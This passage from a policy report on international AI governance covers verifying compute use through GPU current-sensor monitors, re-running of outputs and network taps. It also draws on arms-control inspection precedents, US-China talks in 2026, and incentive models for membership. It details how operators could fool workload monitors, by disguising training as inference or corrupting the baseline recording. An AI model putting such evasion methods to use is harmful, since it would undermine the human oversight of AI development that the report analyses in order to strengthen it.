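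A state could make its declaration more convincing by adding purchase records, import records and electricity bills for large sites. Verifiers could compare these with manufacturers' sales records. A data centre left out of the declaration would cause discrepancies in several sets of records unless the state falsified all of them consistently.

### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers began to test some of the technical layers in 2026. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A program trained on the recordings could tell training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

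They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It recognised at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. An additional rule raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheater would need more chips or more time, and would be easier to detect in other ways.

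A program that learns from known disguises may fail against a new one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a monitor only on declared work, also using a single H200, and had it raise an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

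The monitor is only as reliable as its original recording of the declared work. When the recording left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which would alert a verifier to the mistake. But if an operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Verifiers would have to supervise the recording closely and occasionally test the monitor with work they knew to be training, although Kimpson found that this test does not expose every kind of corruption.

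False alarms would also be a problem in a large data centre. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 29,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 3,000 an hour. They could respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run uses many chips at once. Members would also need to agree on a procedure for unexplained alarms, starting with a request for clarification and perhaps ending with a temporary shutdown of the chips.

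Re-running has also become more precise. Small rounding differences between machines can make it hard to tell an honest result from a false one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that verifiers can reproduce a model's outputs exactly on common Nvidia systems if the operator records details such as the type of chip, the exact weights and how it divided the work among chips. Checking enough samples would take only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, regardless of how many requests the operator served. The result applies to inference, so it can help establish which model a company is running but not how the company trained it.

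Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that entered or left. The operator would keep the original data, and verifiers could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for checks in a secure facility. This would make it much harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, though it would not stop the training itself. They estimated that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

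Two companies are trying to combine such components. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and re-running on a rack of H200s, as described in its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to confirm where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute's experts will try to defeat it without showing Lucid their plans, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

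The second project should produce better evidence than a company's demonstration of its own product, but it is still small. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the project can't detect undeclared machines. It also reports Amodo's view that the mathematical methods have advanced well, while work on physical security and on installing taps correctly is behind schedule. An AI body could support such tests in several member states now, and make a technical method compulsory only after outsiders had repeatedly failed to break it.

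### Evidence for each membership condition

For each of the seven minimum conditions for admission, the table lists evidence that a body could obtain today and what technical checks might add. The matching is original to this report.

| Condition | Evidence available now | What technical checks could add |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority over developers | Published law and the regulator's files | Nothing |
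| Common compute threshold | Chip counts, customer records, power bills and site visits | Accounting for each data centre's total computing |
| Independent safety assessment | Case files and interviews with evaluators | Proof that the model in use is the one that evaluators tested |
| Power to halt | Past orders, exercises and visits to confirm that chips are off | Continuous evidence that the chips stay off |
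| Security of weights | Domestic audit certificates | Limits on data leaving the building, and records of it |
| Incident reporting | The national register, foreign reports and whistleblowers | Logs for investigating a known incident |
| No hosting of halted runs | Customer records and site visits | Re-running samples to identify what a customer is training |

The compute threshold and the ban on hosting halted runs depend most on technical checks, because a developer can break either without the breach appearing in the regulator's records. For very large runs, chip counts and site visits would already provide useful evidence. A data centre with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations by itself, so inspectors could rule that out by counting its chips, without knowing anything about its customers.

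When a frontier state or host state applies to join, a body could ask it for a list of its large data centres, records of its AI chip purchases, and written consent to random inspections. The consent should cover places not on the list, as the Additional Protocol does for nuclear sites. Norway already requires data centre operators to register, so it would have less to do than a state with no such requirement. The body could require sensors or taps later, once they had proved reliable.

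Cankaya warns in a working paper against relying on compute totals alone. The amount of compute a state used for training does not show whether a developer tested the model or gave it to people who should not have it. A body whose rules cover how developers use their models would eventually need evidence about individual workloads.

### What remains hard to verify

Companies often use their most capable models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. Verifiers who examine only public products would miss this use. Re-running could show which model a company was using inside a monitored data centre, but the company could use an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect. Verifiers would have to examine what people asked the model to do, and a small amount of misuse could fall within the margin of error.

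Progress in algorithms is even harder to monitor, because a better training method can fit in a short file or in a researcher's memory. At the rate of progress that the superintelligence draft assumes, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take only 290 of the same chips a little over four years from now, and satellites would be unlikely to detect them. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while others prepare defences.

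Their six layers do not cover small training runs, partly by choice, because checking every small cluster would intrude on universities and perhaps on people's own computers. But a developer can adapt an existing model with far less compute than it takes to train a new one. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips in different places could carry out one large run together. A body that exempted small sites would have to set the size limit low and add up all the chips that one owner controls.

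The quality of safety work is hard to verify for a different reason. With the right equipment, verifiers could confirm that a developer ran an agreed test on the right model and reported the true score, but they couldn't confirm that the developer looked seriously for problems the test didn't cover. To check that, an AI body would still depend on auditors who read case files and interview evaluators.

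## Verification between states that do not trust each other

Inspectors cannot enter a data centre or open a regulator's files without the government's permission, and a government has the most reason to refuse a rival. But the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear missile sites during the Cold War, despite having different political systems and thousands of warheads aimed at each other.

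### The INF Treaty and New START

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Together they had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each could inspect the other's missile sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the five after that. Each also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

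Inspections were among the hardest terms to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the United States first proposed to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the United States asked for access to only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought they would detect enough.

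Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Because the alleged violation came after inspections had ended, it supports making inspections permanent more than it counts against inspections in general.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces.

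Inspections under the New START treaty continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

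States can inspect each other for years without sharing values or a foreign policy, but the inspections may stop if one of them arms the other's enemy in a war. An AI body should expect some members to stop cooperating during a crisis, which is when the others would most want information.

### Why thorough inspections can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman examine why rivals so rarely agree to limit weapons when an arms race costs both of them so much. Fear of cheating explains only part of this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. But those inspectors would also learn things that would help their own government in a war. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

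Their model makes the requirement for transparency precise. If we leave out a factor for discounting the future, a state will keep its promise when:

*[p + d × (1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − c*

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the reward for complying, which the state loses if it is caught or if its success becomes known. *G* is the gain from successful cheating, and *c* is the cost of trying.

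With invented values of 0.1 for *p*, 10 for *R*, 60 for *G* and 1 for *c*, monitors need at least a 44% chance of detecting an attempt. If *G*, the value of successful cheating, is 90 instead, they need at least a 78% chance. If inspections that catch more than 60% of attempts would reveal too many military secrets, the two states could make a deal in the first case but not in the second.

In the model, distrust alone does not prevent a deal. If monitoring revealed only whether a state complied, the two sides could always agree on some level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman obtain similar results when both sides can arm and monitor each other, which is closer to the position of the United States and China.

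Some historical evidence supports this. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that hid weapons programmes and protected him. Iraq had suspended those programmes by 1996, but feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

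Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. Otherwise, a state could hide a violation by refusing inspectors entry. The Iraqi case complicates this rule, because a state may also refuse entry to protect an unrelated secret. An AI body should therefore first offer the state another way to answer the suspicion.

Fear of espionage can also be an excuse. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders concluded that their military's objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting Soviet power. Secrecy is also not the only obstacle to an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that how to enforce a deal matters only once both adversaries are open to one.

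### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

The conflict between transparency and security is in some ways worse for AI than for missiles. An inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while seeing a missile does not give the inspector a missile. The same building may also hold training methods worth billions of dollars, customers' private data and work for the armed forces. States could also gain more by cheating successfully. War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence, warns that some nuclear agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, while an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly.

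Even a count of chips would be sensitive. The United States restricts chip exports to slow China's AI development, and American officials could use an accurate count of China's working chips to judge how well the restrictions were succeeding. China might refuse the count even if it had no forbidden project to hide, for the same reason that Britain refused inspections of its supplies.

| Check | What it would show | What else it could reveal | Possible protection |
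|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether a site could carry out a large training run | Shortages, suppliers and the layout of the site | Covers over unrelated equipment, and an agreed route |
| Measuring power | How hard the chips are working | When secret projects start, and perhaps details of a model | Reports of totals only, after a delay |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether the operator described its work truthfully | Weights, training data and methods | Sealed computers that never leave the site |
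| Interviewing staff | Inconsistencies in the operator's account | Technical secrets, and people whom spies could recruit | Agreed topics and inspectors whom both sides accept |

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on emerging technology and arms control, argues that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage. An electrical current sensor precise enough to tell training from other work might also help a rival infer how a company trains its models. Negotiators should therefore choose the least revealing sensor that can detect a serious violation, even if a more precise one is available.

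States would accept inspections more readily if military and commercial work were done at separate sites. Coe and Vaynman use similar reasoning to explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. An AI agreement could likewise start with commercial data centres. Military training runs would still go uninspected, although members could narrow this gap by capping the chips or electricity at each exempt site.

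### Four ways to protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect secrets through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, and ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

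A data centre operator could use much the same rules. It could turn off screens and cover equipment labels, then let inspectors choose which server racks to open. But managed access has been little tested in a serious dispute, since no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have hesitated to make an accusation that an inspection might not confirm. An AI body could avoid that problem by making most inspections routine or random, so that they don't depend on one government accusing another.

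Inspectors from third states offer another form of protection. An American company that would never admit a Chinese engineer might admit a Swiss or Singaporean one. In theory, such an inspector could see everything and report only whether the site complied. However, Coe and Vaynman point out that a state may doubt this arrangement because the inspector may be biased or the rival may recruit or infiltrate the inspection team. The CIA infiltrated UN inspection teams in Iraq. An AI body could let each state reject a limited number of named inspectors, but it would also have to forbid inspectors from taking jobs with developers for several years afterward.

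States can also build the inspection equipment together. If the inspectors supply a monitoring device, the host may fear a hidden transmitter, and if the host supplies it, the inspectors may fear false readings. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that could confirm certain properties of plutonium from weapons without revealing the classified measurements. They made good technical progress but never used the equipment to verify an agreement. For AI, each side could examine the designs and then dismantle randomly chosen devices before installing the rest. Baker and colleagues recommend small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, but in 2025 they wrote that engineers still had to build them.

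The most protective option is a check that discloses only whether a state is complying, as the INF sensor was meant to do. A sealed computer inside the data centre could re-run samples of the declared work and give inspectors a yes or a no. One answer a day comes to 365 bits a year. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 trillion bits, so leaking it through the answers alone would take about 22 billion years.

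That calculation assumes that the device has no hidden way to send data. Inspectors could also learn a lot from yes-or-no answers if they could ask anything, so both sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could in principle replace the sealed computer. Proving an entire frontier training run this way would probably require far too much extra computing to be practical soon.

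### Friends first, everyone, or a safety test

These protections mean that verification needs less political agreement, but they do not determine whom to invite. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy brief, compares three groups that could write safety standards. It rates each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work and how much expertise it has.

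| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, the EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad range of countries | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

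The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they show what each choice would sacrifice.

One argument for starting with like-minded states is speed. Friendly governments already exchange intelligence, and their institutes have compared test methods. They could find mistakes in an audit procedure before a rival can exploit them. Coe and Vaynman also expect relatively open states to reach arms control deals with each other more easily, because each can already learn a great deal about the other from public sources. A working system among friendly states would also give China something specific to accept or reject.

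But such a group would do the most checking among the states that suspect each other least. It might also base its rules on its members' own laws and leave China to choose between accepting them and staying out. On 16 November, Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, was asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She said that states should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles. Like-minded states can also stop agreeing. The United States signed the Seoul Declaration in 2024 but was not among the nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November 2026.

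The case for including every state from the start is that governments are more likely to keep rules they helped to write. Training costs are falling, so a country with no frontier developer today may have one in a few years, and it would be better for that country to join before it has an industry to protect. If every state were a member, developers also couldn't avoid the rules by moving to another country. But universal membership would cause delays. According to the policy brief, the main international standards bodies usually revise a standard only every five years, and several generations of AI models appear in that time. Members would also be able to vote on inspection rules even though many of them would have nothing to inspect.

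A safety test alone would admit any state that met the minimum conditions and accepted inspection. Its supporters can argue that the danger from a model doesn't depend on its developer's political system, and that the INF Treaty worked without requiring the Soviet Union to hold free elections. The same test would apply to a democracy with weak rules. But deciding whether a state has passed could become as political as the dispute over India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government might also pass on paper and then use its seat to obstruct the body.

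The safety test is the admission criterion with the strongest case for a body meant to restrain frontier development, because neither a group of like-minded states nor a slow universal organisation is likely to bring the United States and China under the same working rules. Like-minded states could still run the first trials if they published their methods and did not make their own political arrangements a condition of entry. Every country could receive incident warnings immediately, since that requires no inspection.

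### Can anyone verify a closed state?

Some critics would object that a safety test cannot work in a closed political system. In a country with free courts and a free press, an engineer who discovers a secret training run can tell a journalist and has some hope of legal protection. Under a dictatorship, the engineer might go to prison, and newspapers would not print the story. These critics would therefore count democracy as part of the evidence that a state keeps its promises, and would consider a test of a state's values to be a test of safety.

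Good historical evidence supports the concern. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, so a large workforce does not guarantee a leak. In Iraq, even inspectors with exceptional powers needed an insider. The government hid most of its biological weapons programme from them for years after the Gulf War, and Coe and Vaynman report that the discovery followed the chance defection of Saddam's son-in-law.

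The reply is that inspection can replace much of what a free press would provide. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, so its failure is weak evidence about treaties that have them. The INF Treaty had them, and American inspectors monitored a Soviet missile factory while the Soviet Union was still a one-party state. Democracies can also keep large secrets. The United States employed more than 100,000 people on the atomic bomb during the Second World War without the public finding out.

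Inspection can largely make up for the lack of a free press at declared sites, where inspectors can count chips themselves. It is less effective for finding undeclared sites, which often depends on a tip. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, confidential programmes through which employees could report only violations of the agreement, and consider how to protect those employees from their own governments. They acknowledge that the results would depend on how many people knew of a violation and how loyal they were. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis abroad and take their families along, but the war began before inspectors could make real use of it. China would be unlikely to agree to such a rule for its AI engineers, and the United States might not either.

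A closed state also has more to lose from each visit. Coe and Vaynman explain that where the government controls the press and the army runs the relevant sites, inspectors may discover corruption, economic weakness or dissent that the public does not know about. So the states that most need inspection will often resist it most. This is a practical reason to demand more physical access where there are fewer independent sources, and to protect unrelated secrets more carefully in return. It does not justify excluding a closed state that accepts this access.

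### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety but have not agreed to verify anything. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials supported the talks partly because the talks could reveal China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can infer this motive and may say less as a result.

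In September, negotiators proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). They also agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

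US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). This topic overlaps with one of the minimum conditions for admission. But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

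Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This principle is welcome but extremely difficult to verify. An inspector would need access to military command systems, and even then might not be able to tell whether an officer had considered a decision or approved it without thought.

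The two countries continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad by Chinese customers. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. He wrote that the next round of the dialogue was still due that month, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

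An incident channel requires little of either side, since each decides what to report, but it could become a first step towards verification. If China warned the United States about an incident that American companies had also observed, American officials could compare the two accounts. Repeated accurate warnings would be modest evidence that the Chinese authorities knew what their developers were doing, and China could judge American warnings in the same way.

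### Separate bodies that recognise each other's tests

The United States and China may never join the same AI body. The United States belongs to the International Network of government evaluators and China to WAICO, and each organisation could develop its own tests. Recognising each other's tests would let a regulator on one side use results from the other, so a developer would not have to hand its model to a foreign government.

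Other fields have arrangements of this kind. American and Chinese organisations that accredit laboratories belong to an international arrangement whose members evaluate one another and then accept laboratory results from each other's countries. It covers work such as chemical analysis and electrical testing, though regulators can still insist on their own tests. Brazil and Argentina, once rivals with secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each inspects the other's nuclear facilities. The IAEA works with the agency to avoid duplication but reaches its own conclusions.

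AI bodies could start by publishing their test methods, such as how they measure a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack. They could then give their evaluators the same practice model, in which its designers had deliberately hidden a dangerous capability, and compare what the evaluators found. Using a practice model would mean that neither side had to reveal a commercial one. If Chinese and American teams regularly found the same problems, each would have some reason to accept the other's reports.

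Competent evaluators may still be dishonest or acting under orders. A national institute could test a weakened version of a model and report the result truthfully. The other state would need proof that the developer had deployed the same version that was tested, which is possible for a public model but much harder for one that a company uses only internally. Developers might also take their models to whichever body was more lenient.

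For these reasons, recognition should begin with test reports and leave approvals to each government. A US regulator could read a Chinese report and still refuse the model or ask for further tests. Recognition would avoid some duplicated work and give the two sides practice in questioning each other's evidence, but it would not reveal undeclared data centres.

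## Benefits of membership, suspension and withdrawal

Supervising developers, halting profitable models and letting inspectors in is burdensome for governments. The resulting safety also protects outsiders, so a government could stay out and benefit from other countries' efforts. To give governments a reason to accept safety conditions and inspections, an AI body needs to offer benefits that only members receive, and it must be able to take them away from a member that breaks the rules.

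### What a good compliance record shows

States comply with most of the treaties they sign, although other states rarely punish violations. Some scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, concluded that enforcement matters little. They attribute most violations to ambiguous rules, a lack of capacity or unexpected social and economic change, and they recommend better dispute procedures, technical help and more transparency.

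Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with their treaties but disputed what this shows about cooperation. They compared it to judging whether rehearsal cuts have harmed a school district's orchestras by counting mistakes at concerts. The orchestras may make about as many mistakes as those in a district without cuts because they have switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may only mean that those treaties require little.

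Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In one hypothetical example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariff again. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a 5% reduction, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the reductions get larger.

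Some treaties fit this pattern. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Enforcement of world trade rules grew stronger as the rules became more demanding. Under the WTO's predecessor, either side in a dispute could veto the ruling, but WTO members adopt rulings automatically unless all of them object.

The INF Treaty is a partial exception, since it eliminated a class of missiles without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues doubted that such agreements were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet political system that built the weapons no longer existed. This argument is less convincing for the INF Treaty, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

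An AI body would demand little of its members by requiring them to publish a national strategy, but a great deal by requiring them to halt a leading company's best model while a foreign rival continues. Governments would be tempted to evade the second requirement unless they expected a serious penalty.

### Do treaties change states or select them?

A treaty can also have a good record because it attracts states that were already willing to comply. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examined Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. The data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for states that had not.

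States began lifting restrictions on payments before they signed the treaty, which makes it look more effective than it was. Starting about four years before signing, the share that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31%. The Fund usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Comparing signatories with other states therefore doesn't isolate the treaty's effect, because the states that chose to sign already differed from those that didn't. After adjusting for hidden differences, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, von Stein found that the legal obligation itself had little effect.

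Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select willing states and constrain them. A government may sign in good faith, face a crisis years later and keep its promise because breaking it would damage its reputation. Reforms that a government makes in order to sign may also be an effect of the treaty.

Simmons had estimated that signing made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, while von Stein's method gave 13. Simmons and Hopkins showed that most of this gap came from other modelling choices, especially how each study handled the time since a state's last restriction. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original estimate.

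Selection would still be useful to an AI body. If only careful states joined, chip sellers and customers could use membership to decide whom to trust, even if joining changed nobody's conduct. Careless states would be no safer, though. To find out whether membership changes conduct, the body should record each candidate's laws and enforcement, starting several years before entry, and keep tracking states whose applications fail or who never apply.

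### When a state would join and cheat

A simple model shows how benefits and detection work together. Suppose that membership is worth *B* to a state and that compliance costs it *C*. A state that cheats avoids the cost, but other members catch it with probability *p*, and it then loses *S*. Staying out is worth nothing, so the state compares:

*join and comply: B − C*

*join and cheat: B − p × S*

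A state does better by cheating than by complying when *p × S* is less than *C*. It does better by joining and cheating than by staying out when *p × S* is less than *B*. A state therefore joins and complies only if *C* is lower than both *B* and *p × S*. In the table, *C* is 6 and *S* is 10.

| Benefit *B* | Chance of detection *p* | Value of complying | Value of cheating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
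| 4 | 0.3 | −2 | 1 | Join and cheat |
| 4 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | Stay out |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | Join and cheat |
| 10 | 0.7 | 4 | 3 | Join and comply |

Better detection alone can deter a state from joining and cheating, but it does not persuade the state to join and comply. Larger benefits alone make it attractive to join and cheat. The body can either combine the two or lower the cost of compliance, *C*. If foreign experts helped the state set up its regulator and reduced *C* from 6 to 3, the state would join and comply even with a benefit of 4 and a 50% chance of detection. When the host state is poor, this help may cost members less than offering larger benefits.

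The second row also shows how a body could have perfect compliance and still achieve little. With those values, states whose costs are below 4 join and comply, and the rest stay out. The states that stay out are the ones that would have to change most, and they might include those with the most advanced developers.

Expulsion is a weak penalty by itself. If a state that cheats can lose only the benefits of membership, *S* cannot exceed *B*, and joining to cheat is better than staying out unless detection is certain. The body would need a further penalty, such as a deposit that the state forfeits or a public finding that drives customers away from its companies.

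Wrongful penalties also weaken the incentive to comply. In the last row, complying is worth one point more than cheating. If the body wrongly punished honest members 10% of the time, they would lose one point on average, and complying would be worth no more than cheating. A state should therefore be able to challenge the evidence before it suffers a heavy penalty.

The model leaves out a lot. Governments cannot measure these values precisely, and a state loses less by halting an AI model if rival states halt theirs too. The chance of detection also varies by rule, so a state might obey a limit on huge training runs, which inspectors can check fairly well, while ignoring the rules on internal use of AI models.

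### Nordhaus's climate club

Economists have studied the free-rider problem most closely in climate policy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled a club whose members set a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from outsiders. The model divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joined only if membership served its economic interest. Without a tariff, no region joined.

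In one example, the club requires a price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. All the other high-income countries are members, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without the tariff, joining would raise American spending on emission cuts from $0.3 billion to $11.9 billion, while the benefit from reduced climate damage would rise only from $7.3 billion to $10.7 billion. With the tariff, the United States would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out, but gain $36.7 billion by joining and taxing the remaining outsiders. Most of the incentive in this example therefore comes from being able to impose the tariff on others.

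Small penalties cannot support very demanding rules. A 5% tariff almost achieved a carbon price of $50, but even a 10% tariff did not bring every region into a club with a price of $100. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower with the $100 target than with the $50 target, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff. An AI body with very strict conditions and modest benefits could similarly supervise less of the industry than one with moderate conditions.

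Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. That is doubtful for AI, since a state that cannot buy chips might restrict exports of minerals that chipmakers need. He also modeled the penalty as profitable for members, because a small tariff earns money for the country that imposes it. But refusing to sell chips loses money for the seller, so chip companies would lobby against it.

### Chips, models, markets and shared research

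Belfield proposes advanced chips as the main reward. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the newest AI chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. A state found noncompliant could regain access by correcting the problem. The proposal follows the NPT's restrictions on exporting nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards.

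The agreement would develop in four stages:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record who owns it, starting with reports from as few as six companies.
2. Sellers document every transfer, and auditors check the records at random.
3. Manufacturers add security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location.
4. Members refuse chips to states that do not take part in the safeguards.

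Belfield thinks the threat of losing access to chips would remain effective because chips become outdated within a few years, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile. A small group of countries could run the system, since the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers that followed the rules would also have a reason to support it, because a "compute haven" with lax rules could undercut them.

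The reward is strongest for host states that import many chips, such as the United Arab Emirates, and much weaker for the United States, whose companies design them. For China, it depends on whether Washington would relax its export controls after China passed the test. Belfield considered an agency of American allies, without China, more likely. If Chinese officials expect to remain cut off whatever they do, access to chips adds nothing to their *B*.

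Members could also offer supervised access to powerful models. This is the easiest benefit to withdraw, because a provider can close an account in minutes, but a state that can download a good open-weight model loses less when its access ends. Members could withhold only newer models, as they could after a failed audit, to avoid harming existing users.

Access to markets matters most to states whose companies sell AI abroad. A ban on AI imports from uncertified jurisdictions would have little effect on a state that hosts data centres but sells no models, though a rule against renting those data centres might affect it.

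Shared research is the hardest benefit to take back, since a member keeps what it has learned. The body should therefore share sensitive work on building better models only with states that have already passed several checks. It should make research on detecting dangerous capabilities available to everyone, unless publication would help attackers, because withholding it from outsiders would make members less safe too.

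### Provisional and tiered membership

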